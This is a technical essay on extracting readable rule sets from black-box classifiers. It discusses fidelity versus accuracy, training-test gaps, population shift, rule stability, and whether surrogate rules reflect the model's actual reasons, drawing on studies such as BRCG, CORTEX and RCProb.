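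A small gap can also mean that neither model learned much. On the liver-patient data, BRCG reached 69.6% accuracy and the forest 69.8%, both below the 71.5% of an empty rule set. A report that rules lose only 0.2 points should include that baseline.

Dash and colleagues gave every classifier in the table the same yes/no features, with thresholds at the deciles. This is the fair way to compare learning methods, but it prevented the forest from splitting a number between two deciles, as it ordinarily could. The rules might lose somewhat more accuracy against a forest trained on the exact numbers.

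None of these figures measures extraction, because BRCG learned from the labels and Dash and colleagues did not count how often its answers matched the forest's. On the Adult data, accuracies of 83.5% and 84.7% are compatible with any fidelity from 68.2% to 98.8%. The figures do show that DNF rules of moderate length can come within a few points of a forest's accuracy on ordinary tables. If an extracted rule set is ten points less accurate than the original model on similar data, the cause is more likely to be a tight complexity limit, a poor search or missing features than the DNF form.

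*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* confirms that the choice of labels matters. Rules fitted to the black box's decisions matched it better than rules fitted to the original labels. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (fidelity − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the model and the rules each predict "no" 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases even if their predictions were unrelated. A fidelity of 92% then gives a kappa of only about 0.56. Biloš and colleagues required their surrogates' average accuracy to be within 3 points of the original model's and their individual predictions to agree with the model's by more than chance. They required both because a surrogate can match the model's accuracy while being right about different cases.

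### Rules for an agent in a grid

In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) fitted BRCG to the decisions of a trained neural network. The network controlled an agent that had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without stepping into lava. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, up to 0.9 more for taking a short route, and −1 for stepping into lava. It earned 1.83 on average, out of a possible 1.9, and reached the goal in 97% of episodes.

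The researchers trained the agent three times from different random starts, ran each version through 500 unseen grids, and recorded its action at every step. They then fitted rules with the AIX360 toolkit, which contains BRCG-light. The agent has three actions, so they split the task into two yes/no questions. One rule set predicts whether the agent will turn or go forward, and another predicts whether a turn will be right or left.

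| Prediction | Condition | How often the agent did this |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | wall ahead | 58% |
| Right | wall to the left | 88% |
| Right | goal to the right | 100% |
| Right | lava ahead AND lava ahead to the right | 85% |
| Right | lava ahead AND empty square ahead to the right AND empty square to the left | 69% |

The paper reports an accuracy of 80% for "turn" and 84% for "right". Both compare the rules with the agent's actions, so they are fidelity scores in the sense used here. It also reports F1-scores of 62% for "turn" and 83% for "right". The F1-score ignores the cases in which the rules and the agent both say "no":

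F1 = 2 × correct "turn" predictions / (2 × correct "turn" predictions + false "turn" predictions + missed turns)

The rules were wrong on 20% of steps and had an F1-score of 62%, which together imply that they correctly predicted a turn on only about 16% of steps. If the two "turn" rules in the table account for all the "turn" predictions, their agreement rates imply that the agent turned on between 24% and 36% of steps. In that case, the rules missed at least a third of its turns and perhaps more than half. Always predicting "forward" would have been right on 64% to 76% of steps, so the rules' 80% accuracy is only 4 to 16 percentage points better.

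The rules for "right" are better, scoring 84%. A constant answer would have scored no more than about 61%, because right and left turns were about equally common. But predicting the agent's move takes both stages. If the second stage is correct 84% of the time on the turns that the first stage detects, the two together predict the correct action on roughly 77% of steps.

Part of the loss arises because the rules used only the contents of a block of six squares, three wide and two deep, while the network received an image of the whole grid. Two positions can look identical in that block but have the goal in different corners, so the agent may turn in one and go forward in the other. No rule set based on those six squares, however long, can be right about both. One could measure this part of the loss by finding the agent's most common action for each of the patterns of six squares (at most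 4,096) and checking how often that action matches what the agent did. The resulting accuracy is the highest that any rule set could reach with these features, and any remaining shortfall is due to the rules.

The agent broke the "wall ahead" rule 42% of the time it applied, so the rule describes the agent's behaviour poorly. McCarthy and colleagues call this rule and the lava rule clear, intuitive rules that the agent should always follow. Some failed episodes may have ended with the agent stuck in one place until it ran out of steps. Each of those steps counts as a separate case, so a few dozen stuck episodes could account for many of the moves into a wall. Counting each distinct position once would show whether this is so.

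The grids were new to the agent, but the paper describes no separate test set for the rules. The scores therefore seem to come from the same steps that the researchers used to fit the rules. Six rules of at most three conditions each leave little room for overfitting, but any overfitting would inflate the scores.

These scores do not measure how well an agent would perform if it followed the rules. McCarthy and colleagues left the network in control to avoid the performance loss that readable agents had suffered in earlier work, so its 97% success rate was unaffected. They suggest that some of the rules could serve as constraints on the agent. The rare cases where a rule disagrees with the network can be the most important ones. Forcing the agent to turn whenever lava is ahead would change its action in only 1% of those situations, but these are the ones in which it walks into the lava.

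### Losses with newer extraction methods

Other extraction methods mostly lost one to four points in studies from 2025 and 2026. These losses are not directly comparable, because the studies used different scores and not all of them tested on new cases. In each study, the researchers fitted the rules to an original model or built them from its parts, then scored them against the true labels.

| Study and data | Original model | Rules | Number of rules | Cases used for scoring |
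|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopanja and colleagues, credit | 73.9% accuracy | 69.5% | 12 | apparently the cases used for fitting |
| Kopanja and colleagues, waveform | 78.9% accuracy | 77.3% | 53 | apparently the cases used for fitting |
| Obregon, random forests | 0.851 macro-F1 | 0.828 | 20 | held-out |
| Obregon, boosted ensembles | 0.859 macro-F1 | 0.829 | 15 | held-out |
| Gamal El-Din and colleagues, Adult | 84.3–84.6% accuracy | 81.7–83.2% | 29–85 | held-out |

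The first two rows come from *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025). The method grows a decision tree on a neural network's predictions, with a higher penalty for errors on rare classes, and turns each path through the tree into a rule. *CORTEX* tests it on eight data sets, with 100 runs each. The largest loss was 4.4 points, on the credit data. Fidelity there was 87.5%, so by the formula above the network was right in about two thirds of the cases where it and the rules disagreed.

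Six of the eight data sets have more than two classes, so the network and the rules can give different answers that are both wrong. Such disagreements don't reduce accuracy. On the abalone data, which have 29 classes, the rules disagreed with the network on 16% of cases but were only 0.2 percentage points less accurate. The network was right on only 27% of cases, so there were few correct answers for the rules to get wrong.

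The loss on new cases is probably larger than *CORTEX* reports. The researchers trained the networks on 70% of the data, then built the surrogates from the test data and apparently scored them on the same cases. An ordinary decision tree in the same comparison had a fidelity of exactly 100% on all eight data sets, which would be very unlikely on cases the tree had not been fitted to.

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) tested its rules on held-out cases. The method takes the rules from an ensemble's trees, merges them in pairs and prunes the result to produce an ordered list. Across 23 data sets, its rules agreed with the forests on 91.6% of cases and with the boosted ensembles on 91.0%. The rules' macro-F1, which averages the F1-score over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one, was 0.02 lower than the forests' and 0.03 lower than the boosted ensembles'.

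An ordinary decision tree that Obregon trained on the labels had the same macro-F1 as the extracted rules, 0.828, and took a hundredth of a second to fit instead of several seconds. Extracting rules from the ensemble therefore didn't improve classification over the tree, but the probabilities attached to the rules were much more reliable than the tree's.

Rule extraction can also distort or remove the original model's probabilities. In an earlier version of Obregon's method, more than 70% of the rules gave a probability of exactly 100%. One of these rules predicted that freezing would work for any patient with warts who was aged 50 or under and treated within about eight months. *RCProb* found the same rule but gave it a probability of 95.6%, and the treatment worked for six of the seven held-out patients it covered. BRCG's rules have no probabilities, so a bank that replaced its risk scores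 with them might keep most of its accuracy but lose the ability to move its cut-off.

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact network to imitate a larger one, with the aim of running networks on small, low-power chips. The compact network's units contain adjustable curves, and the method builds rules from their shapes. In the main test on the Adult data, the rules were 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the compact network. A typical rule has only about two conditions, but each requires a weighted sum of up to seven features to lie between two limits. A person would find that much harder to check than "debt over $1,000", so the rule counts make these rule sets look more readable than they are.

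A small decision tree classifies the cases the rules do not cover, and the accuracies in the table include its answers. On the covered cases alone, the rules were right 84.5% to 87.2% of the time, which is higher than the network's accuracy on all cases. This does not make the rules better than the network, because they leave out the hard cases. In one test, even the full network was right on only 71.9% of the uncovered cases. A fair comparison would score the rules and the network on the same cases.

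On the Adult data, a larger rule set covered more people than a smaller one but was less accurate overall for each of five networks. The extra rules applied to cases that the small tree had classified more accurately.

Dash and colleagues ran BRCG on the same two data sets. Learning directly from the labels, it reached 83.5% accuracy on Adult and 85.3% on the telescope data. The best *Bern2Edge* rules reached 83.5% on Adult, in a separate test of the method's settings, and 84.4% on the telescope data. The studies prepared and split the data differently, so the small gap on the telescope data is weak evidence that BRCG is more accurate. But there is no sign in these results, or in those for Obregon's decision tree, that going through a complex model makes the rules more accurate, as it did for TREPAN in the 1990s. The case for extraction therefore rests on wanting to describe the model. For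 a bank that only wants accurate rules, a sensible first step is to learn some directly from its labels and see whether extraction does any better.

### How to read an accuracy-complexity curve

An accuracy-complexity curve, such as those Dash and colleagues plotted, shows the test accuracy that rule sets of each length can reach. They joined only the Pareto-efficient points, meaning those for which no other point is better on simplicity or accuracy and at least as good on the other. On a chart with a horizontal line at the original model's accuracy, the distance from the curve up to the line is the accuracy lost at each length.

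Obregon's results for random forests form a small curve of this kind, with each point from a different extraction method. Complexity in the table is the average number of rules plus the average number of conditions, which matches the definition used for BRCG. The original forests had a macro-F1 of 0.851.

| Method | Complexity | Macro-F1 | Loss against the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefragTrees | 21 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
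| inTrees | 58 | 0.778 | 0.073 |
| *RCProb* | 132 | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 185 | 0.834 | 0.017 |

Accuracy rises steeply with complexity at first and then nearly levels off. Increasing complexity from 21 to 58 recovers most of the loss, while the last step adds 53 units for a gain of 0.006, too small for Obregon's tests to distinguish from chance. RuleCOSI+ is both simpler and more accurate than the decision tree trained on labels, which would have a complexity of about 242 and a macro-F1 of 0.828.

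The table includes losses as different as 0.02 and 0.31, and a loss is meaningful only alongside the length of the rule set. The loss of 0.02 comes from rule sets with over a hundred conditions, which few people would read to the end. DefragTrees needs only about three rules, but it agreed with the forest on just 76% of cases. Length has to include conditions as well as rules, because DefragTrees' rules have nearly five conditions each on average and inTrees' have fewer than three.

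The curve flattens at different points on different datasets. It flattens early on the Adult data, where alternating minimisation's short rules were almost as accurate as BRCG's long ones, and later on the telescope data, where the gap in accuracy was larger.

The highest point on a curve usually overstates a method's accuracy. On the heart data, BRCG's curve peaks at 81.3%, only 1.2 points below the forest, but the researchers needed the test scores to find that peak. They also ran nested cross-validation, which chooses C by splitting the training data again and uses the test data only for the final score. This gave the 78.9% in the earlier table, which is 3.6 points below the forest.

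Dash and colleagues attribute the difference on small data sets to the uncertainty of the test scores. As a rough estimate, if ten values of C were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 2.4 points, the best of the ten would look about 3.7 points better than it was. The actual effect is smaller because every value of C is tested on the same patients, so the errors are not independent. On large data sets, BRCG may also have found worse rules because nested cross-validation requires many more runs and the researchers gave each one less time.

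Comparisons at fixed "levels" of complexity need the same care. *Interpretable optimisation-based approach for hyper-box classification* (2025) compares BRCG with five other methods at three levels, all learning from true labels. Decision trees are limited to 4, 8 or 16 rules, depending on the level. The researchers found no way to cap BRCG's total number of rules, so they varied its complexity penalty instead. (The original BRCG does have a cap, the limit C.) They tried penalties from 0.01 to 0.1 at the first level, and also allowed 0.001 at the third. A higher level therefore permits longer BRCG rules without requiring them, and BRCG's rules at level one may be longer or shorter than a tree's. It is better to compare the methods by the number and length of the rules they produce than by level.

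When the rules are extracted from a model, the chart needs a second curve for fidelity, since the most accurate rule set may not be the one that best matches the model. On the telescope data, Gamal El-Din and colleagues obtained one set of about 24 rules that matched the network on 94.6% of cases and was 82.8% accurate, and another of about 44 rules that matched it on 91.8% and was 84.4% accurate. The longer set disagreed with the network more often but was right in a larger share of the disagreements. If the network were 85% accurate, for example, it would be right in 70% of its disagreements with the shorter set and 54% of those with the longer one. The longer set is therefore the better choice for predicting telescope signals, and the shorter one for describing the network.

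## Why do extracted rules do worse on new data?

BRCG picks the rule set that agrees best with the original model on the fitting cases, and part of that agreement is luck. A clause may suit these particular applicants by accident, so the rules usually score lower on the next ones. This drop is the training-test gap. Extracted rules have one gap in fidelity and another in accuracy, and their sizes can differ greatly, as in these invented examples:

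| Example | Score | Fitting cases (%) | New cases (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that memorised its labels | Network's accuracy | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| | Rules' fidelity | 92 | 91 | 1 |
| | Rules' accuracy | 92 | 79 | 13 |
| Noisy task, few fitting cases | Network's accuracy | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| | Rules' fidelity | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| | Rules' accuracy | 74 | 73 | 1 |

In the first example, the bank fitted the rules on the network's own training cases, and the rules are long enough to copy most of the network's exceptions. They match its predictions almost as closely on new applicants as on the training cases, but they also repeat its mistakes. In the second example, the rules fit chance patterns in a small sample of the network's predictions. They disagree with the network three times as often on new applicants as on that sample, but the task is so noisy that the rules are right in nearly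 half of those disagreements.

The rules' accuracy gap equals the model's accuracy gap plus the change, from fitting cases to new ones, in how much less accurate the rules are than the model. In the first example, the network's gap is 20 points. The rules are 8 points less accurate than the network on the fitting cases and 1 point less accurate on new ones, so their gap is 20 − 7 = 13 points. A large accuracy gap in the rules may therefore come entirely from the original model.

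### How large can the gap be?

BRCG's proof of optimality covers only the fitting cases. A short calculation limits how much worse the rules can do on others.

Write each rule set as a string of symbols, listing the conditions of a clause, then a full stop, then the next clause. With d yes/no features there are d + 1 possible symbols. The length of the string is the number of conditions plus the number of clauses, which is the complexity. There are (d+1)^C strings of length C, so there are at most that many rule sets of complexity C. (Spare full stops at the end take care of shorter ones.)

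Now take one rule set, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and score it on n independent cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that this score exceeds the rule set's true score by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Any of the (d+1)^C rule sets might be the lucky one, so the chance that at least one is this lucky is at most (d+1)^C × e^(−2nε²). Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

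gap ≤ √[(C ln(d+1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

For 100 features and δ = 0.05, the limits in percentage points are:

| Complexity | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 27 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 124 | 54 | 17 | 5.4 |

These are worst cases, and actual gaps are usually much smaller, so the formula is more useful for comparing the effects of its terms. Halving the limit takes about four times as many cases or a quarter of the complexity. Extra features raise the limit only slightly. With complexity 30 and 1,000 cases, going from 100 columns to 1,528 raises it from 27 to 33 points.

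The calculation applies to accuracy if the labels are true labels and to fidelity if they are the model's predictions. It assumes that the fitting cases and the new ones come from the same population, and that the analyst fixed the yes/no features before the cases were drawn. For fidelity, the model must also have been fixed by then.

### Unlimited labels for one kind of input

Extraction can use far more cases than ordinary rule learning because the original model can label any input. With 100,000 cases, the limit of 2.7 points holds for inputs of the same kind. If the analyst generated the cases at random, the limit does not apply to fidelity on real applicants, even if the analyst generates a million more.

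In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied how the choice of inputs affects how well one neural network imitates another. They trained one network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, then trained an identical network to imitate it on 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 related images. The two agreed on over 99% of test images. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, adding artificial images raised agreement on test images, but it stayed below 80%. Agreement on the images used for fitting fell at the same time, which also narrowed the gap between the two. In another test on that task, adding noise or unrelated images gave worse results than the standard method.

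A rule set with a fixed complexity limit should behave similarly. As the number of cases grows, its fidelity on both the fitting cases and new cases should approach the best level that rules within that limit can reach, after which more queries will not help.

### The overfitted-model trap

The original model's own training set is the most convenient data for fitting the rules, but also the riskiest. Suppose a bank's network predicts the true label for 990 of the 1,000 past applicants it was trained on, but for only 80% of new applicants. If an analyst fits rules to the network's predictions for those 1,000, only ten of the predictions differ from the true labels. Any rule set's fidelity and accuracy on these applicants can therefore differ by at most one percentage point. BRCG is in effect learning from the true labels, so the rules describe who defaulted.

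The rules miss the network's mistakes. The network is wrong about one new applicant in five, and an auditor would want to know which ones. For example, it might refuse too many people who have recently moved house. But it makes only ten mistakes on its training applicants, so BRCG has almost no examples of such a pattern from which to learn a clause.

More training cases do not solve this problem. Suppose the network memorised the outcomes of 100,000 applicants, and rules of complexity 30 match 90% of those outcomes. The limit of 2.7 points still applies to the rules' accuracy, because it covers every rule set of that complexity, however the analyst chose it. The rules should therefore be right on at least 87.3% of new applicants. But the limit does not apply to fidelity, because the bank built the network from these same applicants. If the network is right on 80% of new applicants, the two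 accuracies guarantee only that fidelity is at least 67.3%. It may well be higher, but the 90% match on the training cases is no evidence of that.

Stanton and colleagues tested this by splitting a set of training images in half and training ensembles of networks on one half. They then trained single networks to imitate the ensembles, without access to the true labels. Some imitators learned from the ensemble's outputs on the half it had trained on, and others from its outputs on the unseen half. On test images, the first group was more accurate but less faithful to the ensemble. One would expect this if outputs on training images mostly repeat the true labels, while outputs on unseen images reveal more of the ensemble's own behaviour.

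The difference in fidelity was slight, and the best agreement with the ensemble was only about 85%. But the models imitating the ensemble learned from its probabilities, which can reflect uncertainty even about an image it has memorised. BRCG learns only from yes-or-no labels, so it may lose more fidelity.

This problem is easy to detect by comparing the original model's accuracy on its training cases and on unseen ones. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja and colleagues stopped training their networks early to prevent overfitting. On the credit data, their larger network classified 76.9% of its training cases and 73.9% of test cases correctly. Its predictions differed from the labels on 23% of the training cases, so one could have learned a good deal about the network even from those cases. Mairhöfer and colleagues limited memorisation in their forests by not splitting any group smaller than 10% of the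 training cases. A forest of fully grown trees, by contrast, typically reproduces nearly all its training labels.

An analyst can remedy this by fitting the rules on cases the model has never seen, such as recent applications. If the model is a random forest, a partial substitute is to label each training case using only the trees that did not train on it. This is possible because each tree usually trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the cases.

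### Length, tuning and thresholds

Every extra clause gives BRCG another opportunity to fit a chance pattern in the training data, so Dash and colleagues intended the limit C to prevent overfitting as well as to keep rules readable. *NeuroRule* (September 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a long rule set is unnecessary. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen extracted rules from small neural networks on three medical data sets, using an evolutionary method that starts with a population of rule sets and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones.

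Rule sets built only to match the network averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data. When the researchers also rewarded brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14. Accuracy against the true labels on ordinary held-out cases hardly changed, averaging 84.4% for the long rules and 84.7% for the short ones. At least 86% of the conditions therefore added nothing to accuracy. They may still have added fidelity, which the study does not report for held-out cases.

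Choosing C is another form of fitting, which is why the accuracy of BRCG's rules for the heart data, learned from true labels, fell from 81.3% at the top of the trade-off curve to 78.9% under nested cross-validation. Choosing C by fidelity has the same effect. If an analyst picks the best of 20 rule sets on 300 separate cases, that rule set's measured fidelity can be up to 10 points too high, by the same reasoning as before. With 10,000 cases, the limit is 1.7 points.

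Thresholds also vary with the sample. The median debt among 300 applicants is typically about 3 percentiles away from the population median, so a clause meant for the upper half of the population might cover 47% or 53% of it. Thresholds set at deciles depend only on the feature values, which leaves little room for overfitting, but thresholds from trees also depend on the labels. If the analyst includes the test cases when growing those trees, information about the test labels leaks into the thresholds that BRCG uses to build its rules.

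### When the population changes

Rules can match a model perfectly in one population and poorly in another. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two features that always rise and fall together. The model predicts "yes" when the second feature is positive, while the rule predicts "yes" when the first is. Their predictions are identical as long as the features stay together, so no amount of data from that population would reveal the difference. If the features become independent, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls from 100% to 50%.

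The researchers measured this effect for a neural network by fitting rules to its predictions in one place and scoring their fidelity in another. The data covered defendants in two states, students in two school districts and patients in two counties. They compared their own method with MUSE, an earlier method for explaining models with rule sets. Their method tries to make the rules robust by running the model on slightly altered copies of each case. It counts a rule as wrong about a case if the model's prediction differs from the rule's on any of the copies, so it favours rules that still match the model on cases somewhat different from those used to fit them.

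| Data | MUSE, same place (%) | MUSE, other place (%) | Robust rules, same place (%) | Robust rules, other place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75 | 59 | 64 | 61 |
| School | 66 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| Health | 79 | 61 | 73 | 69 |

On the bail data, the robust rules lost 11 points of fidelity in the same place and gained 2 elsewhere. The trade-off was much better on the school data, where they lost 1 point and gained 12. Some of MUSE's drop may be ordinary overfitting, because the "same place" scores were measured on the cases used to fit the rules. Scores on held-out cases from the same place would have separated overfitting from the effect of changing place.

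An analyst could do something similar with BRCG by adding altered cases to the fitting data and labelling them with the model. Verma and Gupta (2021), in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, also found that including unusual cases in the fitting data made rule explanations generalise better when the population changed.

*NeuroRule* ran tests on both unusual and synthetic patients. Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks on the central 80%, 90% and 95% of the data in turn, leaving out patients with extreme values, then tested on held-out central patients and on the extreme ones. They created the synthetic patients by drawing each feature at random within its range, and labelled them with the network. The table gives accuracy against the true labels, averaged over the three splits, for rules evolved without the reward for brevity.

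| Data | Test patients | Network (%) | Rules from true labels (%) | Rules from network, real inputs (%) | Rules from network, synthetic inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | central | 96.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
| | extreme | 87.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 88.7 |
| Heart disease | central | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| | extreme | 74.7 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| Diabetes | central | 73.4 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
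| | extreme | 70.2 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 69.9 |

On extreme patients, the rules extracted with real inputs were more accurate than the network in seven of the nine tests. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short logical rules extrapolate better because they capture general principles. That may be so, but the rules then explain the network poorly where it fails. In the 80% split of the breast cancer data, the rules were right on 90.9% of extreme patients and the network on 75.9%, a gap which means that the rules matched the network's predictions for at most 85% of these patients.

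The three splits do not clearly show whether more data helps. On breast cancer, accuracy on central patients fell from 94.7% to 89.9% as the central share grew from 80% to 95%. But a larger central share also adds more unusual patients to the test, which may hide any benefit.

Rules extracted from synthetic inputs scored on average 3.8 points lower on central patients and 2.3 points lower on extreme ones than rules extracted from real inputs. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to regions with little training data, where the rules have to match the network's unreliable answers. Drawing each feature separately also produces combinations that no patient has. The results are still good enough to make extraction worth trying when the original data is unavailable. The network could have labelled any number of synthetic patients, but the researchers generated only as many as there were real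 ones, so it is unclear how much a larger sample would help.

### Rules that change from sample to sample

Two analysts with different samples can extract different rules from the same model, even if both rule sets have the same fidelity. Suppose clause A matches the model on 0.5 percentage points more of the population than clause B, and the two clauses give different answers for 4% of applicants. With 1,000 fitting cases, B will match the model better than A in the sample about one time in five. With 10,000, this happens less than one time in a hundred. If A's lead is only 0.1 points, it takes about 250,000 cases to make the error that rare.

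Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) designed the method in *Approximation Trees* to address this problem. They extract a decision tree from a forest, using artificial cases made by slightly altering real ones. Before adding a question to the tree, they test whether it would probably be chosen again on a fresh set of artificial cases. If not, they generate more cases.

In one simulation, a tree was extracted from the same forest 100 times. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the method could use up to a million artificial cases for each question in the tree. Fidelity was about 95% with a limit of 10,000 and hardly improved at higher limits, so fidelity can level off while the extracted rules still vary from run to run.

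Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and data from 836 patients. With the extracted tree, a patient answers at most five questions, and the result matches the forest's 90% of the time. The same tree structure appeared in 86 of 100 repeats, with up to 500,000 artificial cases per question. The repeats varied only the artificial cases. They did not test whether a new group of patients would lead to a different forest and so to a different tree, so the stability a clinic would see is probably lower than 86%.

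They point out that instability matters less if the tree replaces the forest, because the tree is then the actual reason for each prediction, even if its structure is partly due to chance. But if the tree is meant to explain the forest, its structure should be reproducible.

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) extends the idea to other readable models. The method groups candidate models by structure. For example, trees with the same features in the same positions belong to one group, even if their thresholds differ. It then generates cases until the winning group would probably win again. For BRCG, a group could be all rule sets whose clauses use the same features. Half a million cases would be too many for BRCG's exact search, but an analyst can extract rules from many smaller samples and count how often each clause reappears.

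SIRUS, one of the rule methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared, does this counting automatically. It grows a new forest on the original model's predictions and keeps the rules that recur in many trees. It splits only at quantiles, because otherwise it would count "debt over $1,000" and "debt over $1,010" as different rules. BRCG users can get the same benefit by calculating deciles once, on a large sample, and using them for every run.

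### A sound test protocol

1. Set aside three groups of cases that the original model did not train on. Use one to fit the rules, one to choose their length and one for a single final test.
2. Choose thresholds without using the test cases.
3. Report the rules' fidelity and accuracy on both the fitting and the test cases, along with the original model's accuracy on its training cases and on the test cases.
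4. Compare the extracted rules with two controls: rules learned from the true labels, and rules extracted from another model trained separately for the same task.
5. Repeat the extraction on resampled cases, retraining the original model as well if possible, and report how often each clause returns.
6. Measure fidelity again on a later or different population.

The final test is much more informative than the theoretical limit on the gap, because it involves only one rule set. With 1,000 test cases, there is at most a 5% chance that the score is more than 3.9 points too high. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 points. Only the accuracy figures and the first control require true labels.

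The second control, which comes from Stanton and colleagues, is to check how often rules extracted from a different model agree with the bank's network. They found that networks trained to imitate a different ensemble often agreed with the original ensemble nearly as well as networks trained to imitate the original did. If the different model's rules match the bank's network on 90% of applicants, a fidelity of 91% for rules extracted from the network itself mostly reflects what any good model of the task would predict.

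The bank has to continue the last step for as long as it uses the rules. If fidelity is 92% on last year's applications and 80% on last month's, the rules no longer describe how the network treats current applicants, and the bank should extract them again from recent cases.

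## Do rules that agree with the model use the same reasons?

Rules can match all of a model's predictions and still depend on a feature that the model ignores. This can happen when two features are correlated in the data, because fidelity measures only whether the outputs match.

Suppose 400 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have both a late payment and an overdraft, and the other 600 have neither. The bank's network rates an applicant as high risk if they have a late payment, and it ignores overdrafts. The two features have identical columns in BRCG's table, so the clauses "late payment" and "overdraft" cover the same applicants and have the same reduced cost. The solver may return either one. If it returns "overdraft", the extracted rule has a fidelity of 100% on these applicants and on any new ones who have both features or neither.

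Nobody in the data has only one of the two features. A model could give either answer in each of those two missing cases, so four different models fit everything the bank has seen:

| "High risk" requires | Both features | Neither | Late payment only | Overdraft only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a late payment | high | low | high | low |
| an overdraft | high | low | low | high |
| at least one of them | high | low | high | high |
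| both of them | high | low | low | low |

An analyst can find out which of the four describes the network by changing one feature at a time. The analyst takes an applicant with both an overdraft and a late payment, deletes the overdraft and runs the network again. The network still predicts "high", but the rule now predicts "low". Deleting the late payment instead changes the network's prediction but not the rule's. These two queries fill in the last two columns of the table and require no access to the network's internals.

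Removing a feature from an applicant may not change the network's prediction even if the network uses that feature. For example, if the network rates anyone with at least one of the two features as high risk, an applicant who has both will still be rated high risk after losing one. It therefore helps to start from applicants with neither feature as well, and add one at a time. The altered applicants may also be unlike anyone in the training data, so the network's predictions for them may be arbitrary. The test is still worth running because the two features may stop occurring together. If the bank began to offer every customer an overdraft, the rule would rate them all as high risk and the network would not.

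Real features rarely match each other perfectly. Even a small difference lets BRCG find the feature the network uses, given enough cases, if a clause on that feature reproduces the network exactly. Coarse thresholds can prevent an exact match. Suppose the network rates applicants as high risk when their debt exceeds a point midway between two deciles, and BRCG can only set thresholds at the deciles. The closest debt threshold then disagrees with the network on 5% of applicants. If "overdraft" agrees with the network on 97%, a rule set limited to one condition will use overdraft instead of debt, however many cases BRCG has.

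Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately produced rules of this kind using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. Their "black box" was a readable rule set, so they knew that it used race and gender but not previous jail terms or missed court dates. They fitted three rule sets to its predictions with a modified version of MUSE, which excluded candidate conditions on unwanted features and rewarded the use of wanted ones.

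| Features in the extracted rules | Fidelity on held-out cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9 |
| Jail terms and missed court dates, without race or gender | 98.2 |
| None of these four | 97.3 |

The second rule set leaves out race and gender, the two features an auditor would most want to know about, and includes two features the model never used. Its fidelity is 0.7 points lower. A BRCG user could try to produce a similar rule set by deleting the race and gender columns before fitting.

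Rules can leave out features such as race and gender and still agree closely with the model if the remaining features can stand in for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove an upper limit on the resulting disagreement. Suppose the best rules that can use all features disagree with the model on 2% of cases, and a second model that doesn't use race or gender disagrees with the original on 3%. Then some rule set without race and gender disagrees with the original model on at most 2 + 2 × 3 = 8% of cases, provided that rules can describe the second model just as well without those features as with them.

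### Rudin's objection and a reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a set of rules matched a bank's model completely, the bank could use the rules and discard the model. So if the bank still needs the model, the rules must be wrong for some applicants. Rudin says that if they are wrong for a tenth of applicants, nobody can trust the rules, or therefore the model they are meant to explain.

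She thinks a more serious misconception is that rules that match a model's outputs must also match its reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that someone will be arrested "because they are black". In her view, ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

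The bank still has the model, so it can run both the model and the rules on any applicant and disregard the rules if their answers differ. This weakens the argument from imperfect fidelity. However, the rules may give the same answer as the model for a different reason, and this check would not detect that.

Whether a rule uses the same features as the network matters more for some purposes than for others. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the feature that the network uses. If the rule uses the overdraft but the network uses the late payment, paying off the overdraft won't change the decision. An auditor may only need to know that the network refuses nine in ten applicants from one district, which a rule can show whether the network uses the address or something that correlates with it. A rule can also suggest where an engineer might look for faults, and the engineer can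 test the suggestion by altering cases. Rudin herself accepts that models approximating a black box can be useful, but proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She also points out that staff have to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that approximates it.

A summary is safer to use if its error is stated. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) derives how many examples are enough to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that an extracted tree's fidelity over a whole population is above a chosen level. Its case study looks for gender bias in language models of the BERT family, which predict missing words in a sentence.

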